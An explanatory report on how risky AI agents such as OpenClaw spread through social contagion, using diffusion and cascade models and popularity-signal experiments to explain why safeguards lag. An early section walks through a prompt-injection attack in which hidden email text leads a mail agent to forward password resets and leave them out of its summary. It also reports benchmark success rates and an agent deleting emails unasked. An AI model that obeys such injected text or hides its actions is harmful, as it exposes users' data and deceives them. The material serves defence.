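# Social contagion in the adoption of risky AI agents, and what it means for safe rollout

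## What AI agents are, why some are risky, and how new products spread

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal that a person has given it. In March 2026, nearly 1,000 people, including students, retirees and office workers, queued outside the Shenzhen headquarters of the Chinese internet company Tencent to have an agent called OpenClaw installed on their laptops (Gordon, 2026, *‘Raise a lobster’*). An Austrian programmer had released OpenClaw for free in November 2025.

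OpenClaw can read its user's files, run commands on the computer and send messages, and it reached a very large number of people while researchers were still finding serious security holes in it. Computer security researchers study the risks of such a program, while research on diffusion, the spread of a new product or practice through a population over time, can help explain how quickly people adopted it.

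### What an agent does that a chatbot cannot

A plain chatbot takes in text and gives back text. If it recommends deleting the wrong emails, nothing disappears until a person deletes them. An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or the command line (a text window for controlling nearly everything on a computer). Its output names a tool and specifies what to do with it. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

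*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires an agent to keep a memory between interactions, plan in several steps, use outside tools, and act without a person approving every step. Many products known as chatbots now have tools and memory too, so whether a product is an agent depends more on its features than on its brand.

How much approval an agent needs is a design choice. *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, compared OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found that the two could do much the same things. But ChatGPT Agent typically asks its user to confirm before it sends an email, and it blocks bank transfers altogether. OpenClaw requires no further approval once the user has set its goals and permissions. Trend Micro sells protection against these risks, which is a reason to be cautious about how strongly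 it describes them, but little reason to doubt its comparison of the two products' settings.

An AI agent can do damage even when no one is attacking it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a user who asks OpenClaw to organise and archive old emails. The program classifies many of them as expired and deletes them without asking. A chatbot that misread the same request would only have made a bad suggestion.

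### Three conditions, and one attack

The worse danger comes from other people. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three conditions that together let an outsider steal data from an agent's user. The agent has access to private data, such as emails or passwords. It takes in untrusted content, meaning any text a stranger could have written. And it can communicate with the outside world, by sending a message or merely by loading a web address that contains the stolen data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses the same conditions but widens the third to include any action that changes something, such as deleting a file or making a payment. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision should meet no more than two of the conditions in one session.

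An agent that manages a mailbox meets all three conditions, since anyone can send it an email. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

1. A person connects an agent to a mailbox and asks it to summarise the new mail each morning.
2. An attacker sends that person what looks like an ordinary advertisement. In white letters on a white background, it also contains an instruction to find any password-reset emails, forward them to a certain address and leave the matter out of the summary.
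3. The agent fetches the new mail, and the advertisement's full text, white letters included, enters the model's input alongside the user's request.
4. The model's next output is a command to search the mailbox for password resets. The surrounding software runs it, as it would run any other command.
5. The results go back into the model's input, and the next output is a command to forward them.
6. The user receives a tidy summary in which the advertisement appears as an advertisement.

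Ideally the model would refuse at step 4, but it can fail to do so because of how language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model takes in one run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside it separates the user's instructions from the material the user wanted it to read. He compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers have largely solved that problem because a database can keep commands and data strictly separate. He thinks nobody may ever fully fix the equivalent flaw in language models, and he advises builders to limit what the surrounding system can do when the model goes wrong.

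Meta's rule is one such limit, because removing any of the three conditions breaks the chain. The agent could read mail only from known senders, work with no access to private data, or send messages only after a person has checked them. Each of these restrictions makes the agent less useful. Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning without checking it, and that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's ordinary mistakes.

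Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for one-shot attacks like these. They do not estimate how often such attacks happen in the real world.

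In another test of these attacks, *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attempts succeeded on average. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but it completed just 52.6% of its ordinary tasks while under attack, down from 75.0%. The two tests' averages are not comparable, because the competition counts every failed draft a contestant typed as an attempt, which lowers its success rates.

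An attacker can send the same email to 10,000 people for almost nothing, and if 0.5% of their agents obeyed it, 50 people would lose their data. The harm an agent can do therefore grows with the number of people who run it, even if the program never changes. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Connecting an agent to a mailbox and a home folder goes against both recommendations.

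### Why products spread, and why their safeguards spread more slowly

The standard account of how new things spread comes from Everett Rogers, an American sociologist whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* reached its fifth edition in 2003. According to eLearning Industry's *The Diffusion Of Innovations*, he began by studying how farmers adopted methods developed by American agricultural universities.

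The share of a population that has adopted a product tends to follow an S-curve over time, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off as the product runs out of new people to reach. According to ORAU's *Diffusion of Innovation (DOI)*, adoption speeds up when a practice moves past opinion leaders, whose judgement others follow, and into the mass audience. Rogers divided the population into groups by date of adoption: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (the last 16%). This order matters for agents because the first people to run one tend to be programmers, who know what a command line can do to a computer, while the steep part of the curve brings in people who do not. Zheng and colleagues describe people without technical training as a growing share of OpenClaw's users.

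Rogers explained how fast a product spreads by five of its attributes, as potential adopters perceive them. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations*, a Newcastle University summary, and teaching material from The Open University define these in nearly the same way. Relative advantage is how much better the product seems than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, needs and past experience. Simplicity is how easy it is to understand and use (Rogers used the opposite term, complexity). Trialability is whether people can try it on a small scale first, and observability is how easily they can see what it does for others.

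Safeguards are also innovations that people may or may not adopt. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), Rogers observed that innovations requiring action now to avoid something unwanted later spread slowly, partly because the reward comes late. He was writing about addiction, but the same structure applies to software, and a comparison on the five attributes shows how much of a disadvantage safeguards have against agents.

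An agent's relative advantage is easier to see than a safeguard's. An agent can clear an inbox on the day its owner installs it. A safeguard works by preventing thefts, so its benefit is hard to notice, while its drawbacks, such as another prompt to answer or a folder the agent cannot open, appear immediately.

OpenClaw is compatible with what people already use, because it takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* (2026) gives this as one reason for its popularity. Safeguards tend to conflict with what users want from an agent. The safest place to run one is a separate machine with nothing private on it, but an agent there is of little use to someone who wants help with their own files.

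The evidence on simplicity is more mixed. OpenClaw was far easier than building an agent from parts but harder to set up than an ordinary app. Zhong Yucheng, a director in Tencent's cloud business, says in Cheng's *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition* that the company planned on five minutes a person at its event and needed 20 to 30 on average. The event spared people that difficulty. Securing the program requires knowing which permissions to refuse and whether strangers can reach it over the internet. Most existing advice assumed expertise, so Zheng and colleagues wrote their guide, with an add-on that changes the settings automatically.

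Trialability, or how easily people can try a product before committing to it, misleads them about both agents and safeguards. A farmer can try a new seed on one field, but someone who tries an agent on a real mailbox exposes the whole mailbox from the first hour. It is nearly impossible to try a safeguard in a way that convinces anyone it works, because a week without incidents looks the same with or without it.

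The gap may be widest in observability. Footage of the crowds outside the headquarters of Tencent and Baidu, the search company, flooded Chinese news sites and social media, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). Permission settings get no such publicity. As the competition showed, a successful prompt injection can also go unnoticed, so people may not see the bad outcomes that might have persuaded them to use the safeguard.

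The result is a safeguard lag, the delay between the spread of a product and the spread of its protections. One way to avoid this lag is default-on protection, which works unless the user switches it off. Because it comes with the product, it doesn't have to spread along its own S-curve.

### Why people who know each other adopt together

An S-shaped adoption curve and a cluster of adopters among friends can both arise in several ways. If six people in an office of ten install the same agent in one week, for example, the agent may have spread from one colleague to another, or something else may explain the cluster.

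Desk-to-desk spread is a form of social contagion, in which one person's adoption raises the chance that another person adopts. A colleague might demonstrate the agent or help set it up. Contagion can also work through social proof, when people take others' choices as evidence that a choice is good or safe. They don't need to know each other, because a popularity signal, meaning a visible count or ranking of other people's choices, is enough. One such signal is the number of stars, or public bookmarks, that a project has on the code-sharing site GitHub. Li and colleagues record that OpenClaw had more than 250,000 stars by 3 March 2026. Such counts are weak evidence of safety, and Zheng and colleagues warn that ratings and download numbers do a poor job of filtering out malicious add-ons.

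The six may instead have installed the agent because they are alike. Connected people tend to share tastes, jobs and habits (homophily), so six keen programmers might each have installed it even if they had never met. Or they may share circumstances. Their employer may have just bought everyone a subscription to a language model, or their city may offer grants to people who build on the agent, as Shenzhen's Longgang district did. Finally, all six may have seen the same advertisement or been invited to the same installation event, in which case the effect of marketing could be mistaken for influence among them.

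Records of who installed what and when will rarely show which of the four explanations is right, because all of them predict clusters of adoption and they can operate at once. The queue in Shenzhen fits all four. The cleanest test is to randomly change what some people see and compare them with the rest.

The cause of a cluster of adoptions determines which measures can work. If adoption is contagious and each new user brings in half a further user on average, preventing 100 risky installations also prevents the 50 that would have followed, the 25 after those, and so on, for a total of 200. In that case it helps to reach the earliest and most visible users, and to hide or correct popularity signals. If homophily explains the cluster, the same effort prevents at most 100 installations and hiding popularity signals changes little, so it is better to find the people likely to want the agent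 and make sure that what they install is safe. If shared circumstances explain it, measures should target whoever sets those circumstances, such as an employer who could attach security conditions to the subscription. If shared promotion explains it, they should target the promoter. For example, an organiser who sets up hundreds of laptops in a day could also lock them down. Default-on protection works under all four explanations, which matters when nobody knows how much each contributes.

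### Trying, keeping and slowing down

Rogers defined adoption as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available", as quoted by EBSCO, a research database company. By that standard, someone who had OpenClaw installed in a plaza and never opened it again has not adopted it. A crowd or a news story can lead people to try a tool (initial use), but whether they keep using it (retention) depends more on how useful they find it. By September 2026 the excitement in China had died down and the United States had more copies of OpenClaw deployed, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026). Installers in China had been charging 500 yuan (about $72) to set the program up, and they also charged to remove it. An abandoned agent may be a greater security risk than one in regular use if it keeps running with all its permissions and nobody updates it.

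Friction and staged release are two ways to slow a product's spread. Friction means deliberately requiring time, effort or attention before an action, for example by making the user confirm each email before an agent sends it. It can fail through habit, when people click without reading, or through displacement, when users or attackers switch to a substitute without the hurdle. Staged release means giving a product to a small group first and widening access when set conditions are met. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends that organisations deploy agents incrementally and keep them to low-risk tasks. Staged release requires someone to control access, as a company does when it runs an agent on its own servers. Once a developer has published an agent's code for anyone to copy, as OpenClaw's did, no one can recall the copies, and only the installers, cloud companies, add-on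 market and default settings can still be influenced.

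## What models of adoption predict when a tool spreads faster than its protections

How far a product's protections fall behind depends partly on how fast the product spreads. Researchers in marketing, economics and sociology have built simple mathematical models of that speed, which differ mainly in their explanation of why one person's adoption affects another's. The reason affects when a safeguard has to be ready, what a promotional event does and how much a default setting can achieve.

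### A race between a tool and its safeguard

The best-known model is Frank Bass's. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), he tested it on past sales of eleven household products and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. A later review, *Diffusion of New Products*, describes the same pattern in many products, services and countries.

Let F be the share of the eventual market that has adopted so far. Bass's equation for the speed of adoption is:

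dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The last bracket is the share of people who have yet to adopt, and p + qF is the rate at which they adopt. The constant p represents outside influences such as advertising and news, and qF, which grows with the number of adopters, represents imitation. If q is larger than p, adoption speeds up until time ln(q/p)/(p + q), where ln is the natural logarithm, and then slows.

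Suppose that for some agent p is 0.01 and q is 0.5 per week. People who don't have the agent then adopt it at a rate of 1% a week at launch, and 26% a week once half the market has it. These values are invented to illustrate the model and don't forecast any real product. They are also much higher than those for household goods, where q is typically around 0.4 per year.

Adoption peaks at week 7.7, when about 13% of the market joins per week. Outside influence, such as advertising, brings in about 8% of the market, and imitation brings in the other 92%. Halving p, the strength of outside influence, still delays the peak to week 9.1, because the few people it brings in are the first ones others copy. Halving q, the strength of imitation, delays it to week 12.4.

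An event that signs up 3% of the market on the first day skips the slowest part of the adoption curve and brings later adoption forward by 1.9 weeks. The same event in week 6, when imitation already drives most new adoption, brings later adoption forward by only about two days.

Now suppose the developer finishes a safeguard at week 6. Everyone who adopted before then is unprotected, and their number depends heavily on the early weeks:

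| Scenario | Adoption peaks at week | Share of market unprotected at week 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 7.7 | 28.5% |
| Outside influence (p) halved | 9.1 | 16.3% |
| Imitation (q) halved | 12.4 | 12.6% |
| 3% signed up at launch | 5.8 | 51.4% |

The launch event signs up 3% of the market but leaves an extra 23% of it unprotected at week 6.

After week 6, the size of the unprotected group depends on whether the safeguard is optional or on by default. Suppose it is optional and 10% of unprotected users, including some who have just arrived, switch it on each week. New users still arrive faster than unprotected users switch it on, so the unprotected group grows until week 11, when it reaches 57% of the market. (If people switch it on continuously instead of in weekly steps, the peak is about 60%.) If every newcomer gets the safeguard by default, the unprotected group peaks at 28.5%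 of the market at week 6 and can only shrink after that. If 10% of the remaining unprotected users switch it on each week, the group falls to 17% by week 11.

Even a default has to come early. If it had been ready at week 5, the unprotected group would have peaked at 19%, compared with 40% if it had been ready at week 7. A later default doesn't protect the copies already running unless the developer can also update them.

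In this model, promotion changes when people adopt but not how many eventually do, so a developer who waits for the safeguard before holding a launch event loses time but no customers. *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn) says the model suits products with no close competitors, so a company that expects a rival to take its users can't rely on this conclusion.

The model also assumes that everyone can meet everyone else, that imitation is equally strong throughout, and that word of mouth is always favourable, so users who lose their files never put anyone off. Forecasts that borrow values from similar past products tend to be too optimistic, because analysts know most about the products that succeeded. Estimating the values directly requires at least four observations of actual sales. In the example above, 12% of the market would have adopted by week 4, and the safeguard would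 have to be ready within a few weeks of the first usable estimate.

### Why a sensible person can ignore a private doubt

Bass's q measures how strongly people imitate, but not why. Two 1992 papers showed that copying other people's choices can be rational, even for someone who has reason to doubt those choices.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A is very slightly more likely to be better. Each person also has private information of equal quality, which favours B for 99 of them. The one person whose information favours A happens to arrive first and goes in. The second person infers that the first person's information favoured A. This cancels out her own information, so she follows the slight initial preference and also chooses A. Her choice reveals nothing about her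 own information, so everyone behind her reasons the same way and all 100 people eat at A.

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named the general pattern an informational cascade, in which a person does best to follow the people who chose before her, whatever her own information suggests. They also calculated how often a cascade leads people to the wrong choice.

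Suppose an agent is equally likely to be worth installing or not, once its risks are counted. Each person forms a private judgement, perhaps by reading a review, that is right two times in three. People decide one after another, seeing what earlier people did but not why, and toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

1. Ann has nobody to watch, so she installs the agent if her own judgement is favourable.
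2. Bob sees that Ann installed it and concludes that her judgement was favourable. If his is too, he installs it. If his is unfavourable, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees that both installed it, but her own judgement is unfavourable. If the agent is good, the chance that Ann and Bob would both install it is 5/9. (They both judge it favourably with probability 4/9, and with probability 1/9 Bob judges it unfavourably but his coin says yes.) If the agent is bad, the chance is only 2/9. What they did therefore favours a good agent by 5 to 2.
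4. Carol's own doubt favours a bad agent by 2 to 1. Putting the two together leaves odds of 5 to 4 that the agent is good, so she installs it.

Everyone after Carol faces the same choice she did, because her installation says nothing about her judgement. They all install it too.

The chance that the crowd is wrong follows from the same numbers. If the agent is bad, Ann and Bob both install it with probability 2/9 and both decline with probability 5/9. Otherwise they make opposite choices, which cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. Eventually one pair agrees, and the chance that it agrees on the wrong choice is 2/(2 + 5), or 29%. Someone who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching even a million people improves the odds very little. If those million people pooled their private judgements, they would almost certainly be right.

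If Bob followed his own judgement instead of tossing a coin, the figure would fall to 20%. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), points out that slightly overconfident people can help everyone behind them in this way, because their choices reveal what they think. A respected early adopter has the opposite effect. If Ann is known to be even slightly better informed than the others, Bob and everyone else defer to her, so the whole crowd is only as reliable as she is.

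Users' private judgements about agents may be right less than two times in three, at least on safety. A new user can quickly tell whether an agent is useful but has little way to tell whether it is secure. If private judgements are right only 51% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade rises to 49%. And if none of the first users checked the agent's security, a high download count contains no information about how secure it is.

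A cascade is also easy to break. Suppose 10,000 people have installed the agent after Ann and Bob. The odds in its favour are still only 5 to 2, because the later choices added no information. If a security researcher then publishes a warning that carries no more weight than one person's private judgement, the odds fall to 5 to 4. The next person with a doubt of her own reaches 5 to 8, declines, and ends the run. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of repeated public information when private judgements are right 75% of the time. Without any, the crowd is making the right choice by the 1,000th person in 81% of cases. This rises to 86% with an average of one public release per 1,000 people, and to 98% with ten.

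In one New Mexico village, 84 farmers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share planting it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The collapse might have been a broken cascade, or people might just have learned from tasting the corn. Either way, every household could notice the drawback at dinner. Users can't notice a stolen password that way, so warnings about agents have to come from people who look for the problem.

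A warning works best on people who have yet to decide. It doesn't remove a copy that is already running, and it does less when people adopt for reasons other than what they infer from others' choices. For example, if each new user makes an agent more useful by writing add-ons or answering questions, the reasons to install it grow with the number of users. More information isn't always better, either. The 2021 survey shows that a single early announcement, only slightly more reliable than a private judgement, can lead everyone to make the same choice before any of them has acted on their own information. A vague early assurance that an agent is safe could do this.

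Banerjee suggests a more direct remedy, which is to keep the first few people from seeing one another's choices, so that these choices reveal what each person knew. People might all agree to this before knowing their places in the queue. For agents, it would mean hiding download counts for an initial period. More detailed counts might also help, because cascades form less readily when people can choose among many gradations of action than when they can only say yes or no. A public star count, for example, counts someone who bookmarked an agent after testing it on an empty machine the same as someone who gave it access to a mailbox.

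### How one person can stop a spread

People may also wait for others to adopt a tool first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the share of a group that must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, where a larger crowd makes arrest less likely, but he also listed the adoption of innovations as a use.

Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot even if no one else does, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs to see two rioters takes the place of the person who needs to see one, nobody joins the first rioter. A newspaper would describe a radical mob in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other, although the two crowds differ by only one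 person.

Slow early uptake of an AI agent is poor evidence that its developer has time to finish the safeguards later. The agent may have stalled because people don't want it, or because it lacks a few users whose adoption would prompt others to follow. An installation event, a celebrity user or a free offer could supply those users, and the agent could then spread through the whole group without anyone liking it more than before. Safeguards are also at a disadvantage because few people can see others using them, so someone who is waiting for others to go first may wait indefinitely.

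In Granovetter's threshold model, one missing person can stop a spread, partly because the model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds some randomness, so that a person with a threshold of two occasionally acts after seeing only one other person act. Small gaps in the chain then mattered much less, and outcomes became more predictable. A little randomness could also start a spread in a group where nobody would otherwise have acted. It would therefore be unwise to rely on removing one influential user to stop an agent from spreading, or to assume that an agent is contained because its adoption has stalled.

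### When one exposure is not enough

In Bass's model, any adopter can influence anyone else. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes things that spread after a single contact, such as a disease or news, from complex contagions, which people take up only after several others have confirmed them. Unproven technologies are one of the paper's examples of complex contagions.

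Which friendships help an agent spread depends on how many adopters people need to know before they install it. Suppose people install an agent only after two of their contacts have, and everyone in a Berlin office already has it. If one person there has a friend in Lisbon who knows no other adopters, the friend hears about the agent but doesn't install it. Spreading it to Lisbon takes several overlapping friendships between the cities, which Centola and Macy call a wide bridge. A few long-distance ties greatly speed up a simple contagion, which can spread through a single contact. They may not help a complex contagion, which requires several, and can slow it down where they replace local ties.

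Wide bridges can also connect people who live far apart. *Complex contagions* (2022), a later review by Centola, notes that innovations from farm equipment to Twitter memberships have spread from place to place because close ties tend to be nearby, but that overlapping online friendships can also spread them across long distances. Someone who sees six acquaintances post about an agent in one evening gets reinforcement that might take weeks to build up in an office. People in a queue of hundreds outside a company's headquarters also get this reinforcement.

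Researchers disagree about how well distance protects people. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) found that long ties speed up the spread if people sometimes adopt after fewer exposures than they usually need. That seems the safer assumption for an agent that is free and takes minutes to try, since some people will install it out of curiosity after one exposure. Where adoption does need reinforcement, whole groups such as offices, classes or clubs will tend to adopt together. Whoever sets a group's defaults could then protect most of its members at once, if they act when the first few install the agent.

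### The safeguard's own curve

Safeguards are what Rogers called preventive innovations, whose benefit is preventing an event. The models help show how much slow uptake of a safeguard matters. In the worked example, 10% of unprotected users switched on an optional safeguard each week. If only 2% do, the unprotected group grows to 85% of the market at week 14, when nearly everyone has the agent.

Little in any of the models would raise that 2%. In Bass's model, growth comes mostly from imitation, but people can't see who has a safeguard, so they can't copy them. Personal experience doesn't help much either. If an unprotected agent leads to a theft in 2% of months, 98 out of 100 unprotected users get through a month without one.

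Preventive products such as burglar alarms and flood insurance can spread, but people often buy them after a burglary or flood has made the danger visible, or because a lender requires the insurance. In the example, an incident that persuaded a fifth of unprotected users to act would protect fewer people at week 4, when there are few such users, than at week 11. Waiting for an incident also means accepting the losses that happen before it.

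### Recent simulations

In 2026, two groups simulated how firms adopt digital technology and AI. Both built artificial markets in which firms watch one another. This approach allows for more variety than a single equation but requires many more assumptions.

Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026), in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, simulated 1,000 firms adopting a digital technology under three rules, with all firms in a run following the same rule. In some runs, each firm had the same fixed chance of adopting in each period, whatever its neighbours did. In others, a firm adopted when enough of its neighbours had. In the rest, it adopted when enough of the neighbours *outperforming it* had. Only copying more successful neighbours regularly produced a rapid takeoff, in 99% of runs. With a fixed chance, adoption grew slowly and reached half the firms. When firms copied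 neighbours regardless of performance, only 1.2% adopted.

The result for copying the crowd depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. Only 1% of firms started with the technology, and the average firm wanted to see it in 70% of the firms it was watching before adopting. The technology's average return was 150% per period, against 15% without it, and adoption no longer took off when the return was only one and a half to two times as high. The researchers present the model as an explanation of a mechanism, not a forecast.

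The first adopters' position in the network strongly affected whether the technology spread. In one network where the outcome was finely balanced, it took off in 47% of runs when the first adopters were scattered at random, 86% when they were the best-connected firms, and 16% when they were all clustered together. If agents spread this way, giving them first to prominent companies would strongly promote adoption, while a pilot confined to one close group would spread them more slowly and leave more time for testing. Copying successful firms could also favour those without safeguards, because a firm that skips them looks just as successful as one that has them, or slightly more so, until something goes wrong.

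In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated AI adoption by 300 firms over 300 days. A language model made the firms' decisions, and their losses came from running a real agent on 68,058 office tasks in a closed test environment. When firms could buy insurance against those losses, 84.4% ended up using AI, compared with 75.0% when they could not. An average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance available, compared with 4.3 without it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison rests on three pairs of runs with one small language model.

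Insurance pays for damage but does not prevent it. In the simulation, it raised adoption by about 13%, so a safeguard that reassured firms as much would have to cut the harm per user by more than 11% to keep total harm from rising. The simulation assumed that insurance does not make firms more careless. If it does, the required cut would be larger. A safeguard could therefore increase total harm if it reassures firms but does little to reduce the harm per user.

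### What the models leave open

Fitting Bass's equation to an agent's download figures would give a value for q, the imitation coefficient, even if nobody had copied anybody and the pattern came from a series of news reports or differences in how ready people were to adopt. In that case, the size of q would not help predict the effect of hiding popularity counts or cancelling an event.

The models also predict adoption, not harm. The example gives the share of a market that is unprotected in week 11, but the harm also depends on how many attackers are looking for victims, how often they succeed and what each agent can reach. Most of the models also treat adoption as permanent, so they overestimate the size of the unprotected group if people who stop using an agent uninstall it. If those people leave it running instead, the estimate holds, but the group is harder to reach.

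## Experiments on popularity signals, for products and for security features

Researchers have tested popularity signals by randomly varying what people see of others' choices. Experiments with songs, online comments and a health website show that these signals change what people choose. There are fewer experiments on security, and their results are more mixed.

### Which product wins

The best-known of these experiments is Music Lab, a website that Salganik, Dodds and Watts built for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). It offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers. Visitors could play a song, rate it and then download it. The site randomly assigned each visitor either to an independent group, which saw only the names of the songs and bands, or to one of eight "worlds", which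 also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with their download counts. In the second, the site listed them in one column, with the most downloaded at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. Sorting the songs by downloads increased this inequality.

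The outcome also became harder to predict. For each song, the researchers measured how much its share of downloads differed between each pair of worlds, then averaged these differences. The averages were larger than those between random halves of the independent group, and larger still when the site sorted the songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

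If agents compete the way songs did in Music Lab, nobody can know in advance which of several similar agents will end up with most of the users. A security team that waits to examine the winner will start late, and the winner's popularity is poor evidence that it was the best. A more unequal market also helps attackers, because a single flaw in the leading product affects more people. But Music Lab measured each song's share of downloads, so it shows that download counts can help one product beat another, not that they can persuade people to adopt a kind of product they would otherwise have left alone.

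The second experiment also changed two things at once, since a song at the top of a list is both visibly popular and easier to find. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Music Lab data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* and found that position on the page strongly affected what people chose. They concluded that people's response to popularity itself may be substantially weaker than it looks. An online store for agent add-ons that hid its download counts but still sorted by them would therefore keep much of the effect.

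Music Lab's visitors also corrected some of the crowd's mistakes. Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world and found that popularity matched quality more closely in the second half in 15 of 16 worlds. Where the site displayed download counts without sorting by them, the correlation between popularity and quality rose from 0.63 to 0.77. In a follow-up with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although songs with strong appeal eventually recovered. Visitors could hear each song before downloading it, which gave good songs a chance to regain popularity.

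### What one early vote can do

A single false up-vote can start this process. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an early up-vote or down-vote. A false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25% on average.

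False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted further down-votes, but they also prompted other readers to vote the comment up to correct the score, and the two reactions cancelled out. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that this would be easier to explain if the site's readers were generally inclined to be positive, and asked whether the pattern was specific to that site.

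An early vote might affect later votes by drawing different people to vote, or by changing what people think. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could separate the two because the site's records followed the same users over time, showing who voted as well as how they voted. The false votes did attract more voting, but there was little sign that they attracted a different type of voter. The proportion of up-votes also changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

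These results are a problem for anyone who relies on ratings to judge an add-on. Whoever uploads it can arrange its first few favourable ratings, and sellers of GitHub stars make this easy on a larger scale. Honest criticism may be easier to cancel out than praise. The researchers assigned down-votes at random, so they can't tell whether readers would also have offset a down-vote that the comment deserved. If they would, an early warning about a dangerous add-on could prompt favourable ratings that outweigh it.

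Positive herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in comments on economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Its absence from IT comments is mildly reassuring, but technical audiences may still herd when choosing software, because a reader can judge a comment on an IT story by reading it and can't judge a program's security that way. Matthew Jackson, a Stanford economist, asked whether subjectivity or emotional content explains the difference between topics, which can't be determined from the experiment.

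### Whether signals bring in more people

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Damon Centola (2010) tested whether signals from other people lead more people to adopt something at all, whereas Music Lab and the voting experiment concern what people prefer among options they already have. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each a fixed set of six or eight anonymous "health buddies". When someone registered for a new health forum, their buddies received an email about it. Nobody outside the experiment knew of the forum, so advertising and news could not have affected the result.

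The experiment compared clustered networks, where a person's buddies were often also one another's buddies, as in an office, with random networks, where everyone had the same number of buddies but these rarely knew each other. Centola ran six matched pairs of networks for three weeks each, and each network started with a single person. On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, against 38% in the random ones, and joining spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks.

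The advantage came from repeated signals. People were significantly more likely to join after two buddies had joined than after one, and a third added a smaller gain. Signals after the third had no clear effect, although few people received that many. This supports the theory that some behaviours are complex contagions, which need confirmation from several people, at least for an action that was free and took a few minutes. Centola expected more demanding behaviours to need even more reinforcement.

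Fewer than 15% of the people who joined after one signal ever came back to the forum, compared with over 30% after two signals and 40% after three. People may therefore be more likely to keep using a tool that reaches them through several colleagues than one they tried because of a single message. This part of the evidence is weaker, because Centola randomised the networks and not the number of signals each member received before joining. People who joined at the first email may already have differed from those who waited until the third.

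The buddies in Centola's experiment were strangers who couldn't talk to each other. Colleagues can demonstrate a tool and help install it, so the experiment may understate contagion in an office. But colleagues can also pass on complaints, which the experiment excluded because its emails reported only that a buddy had joined.

### Steering people towards a worse security choice

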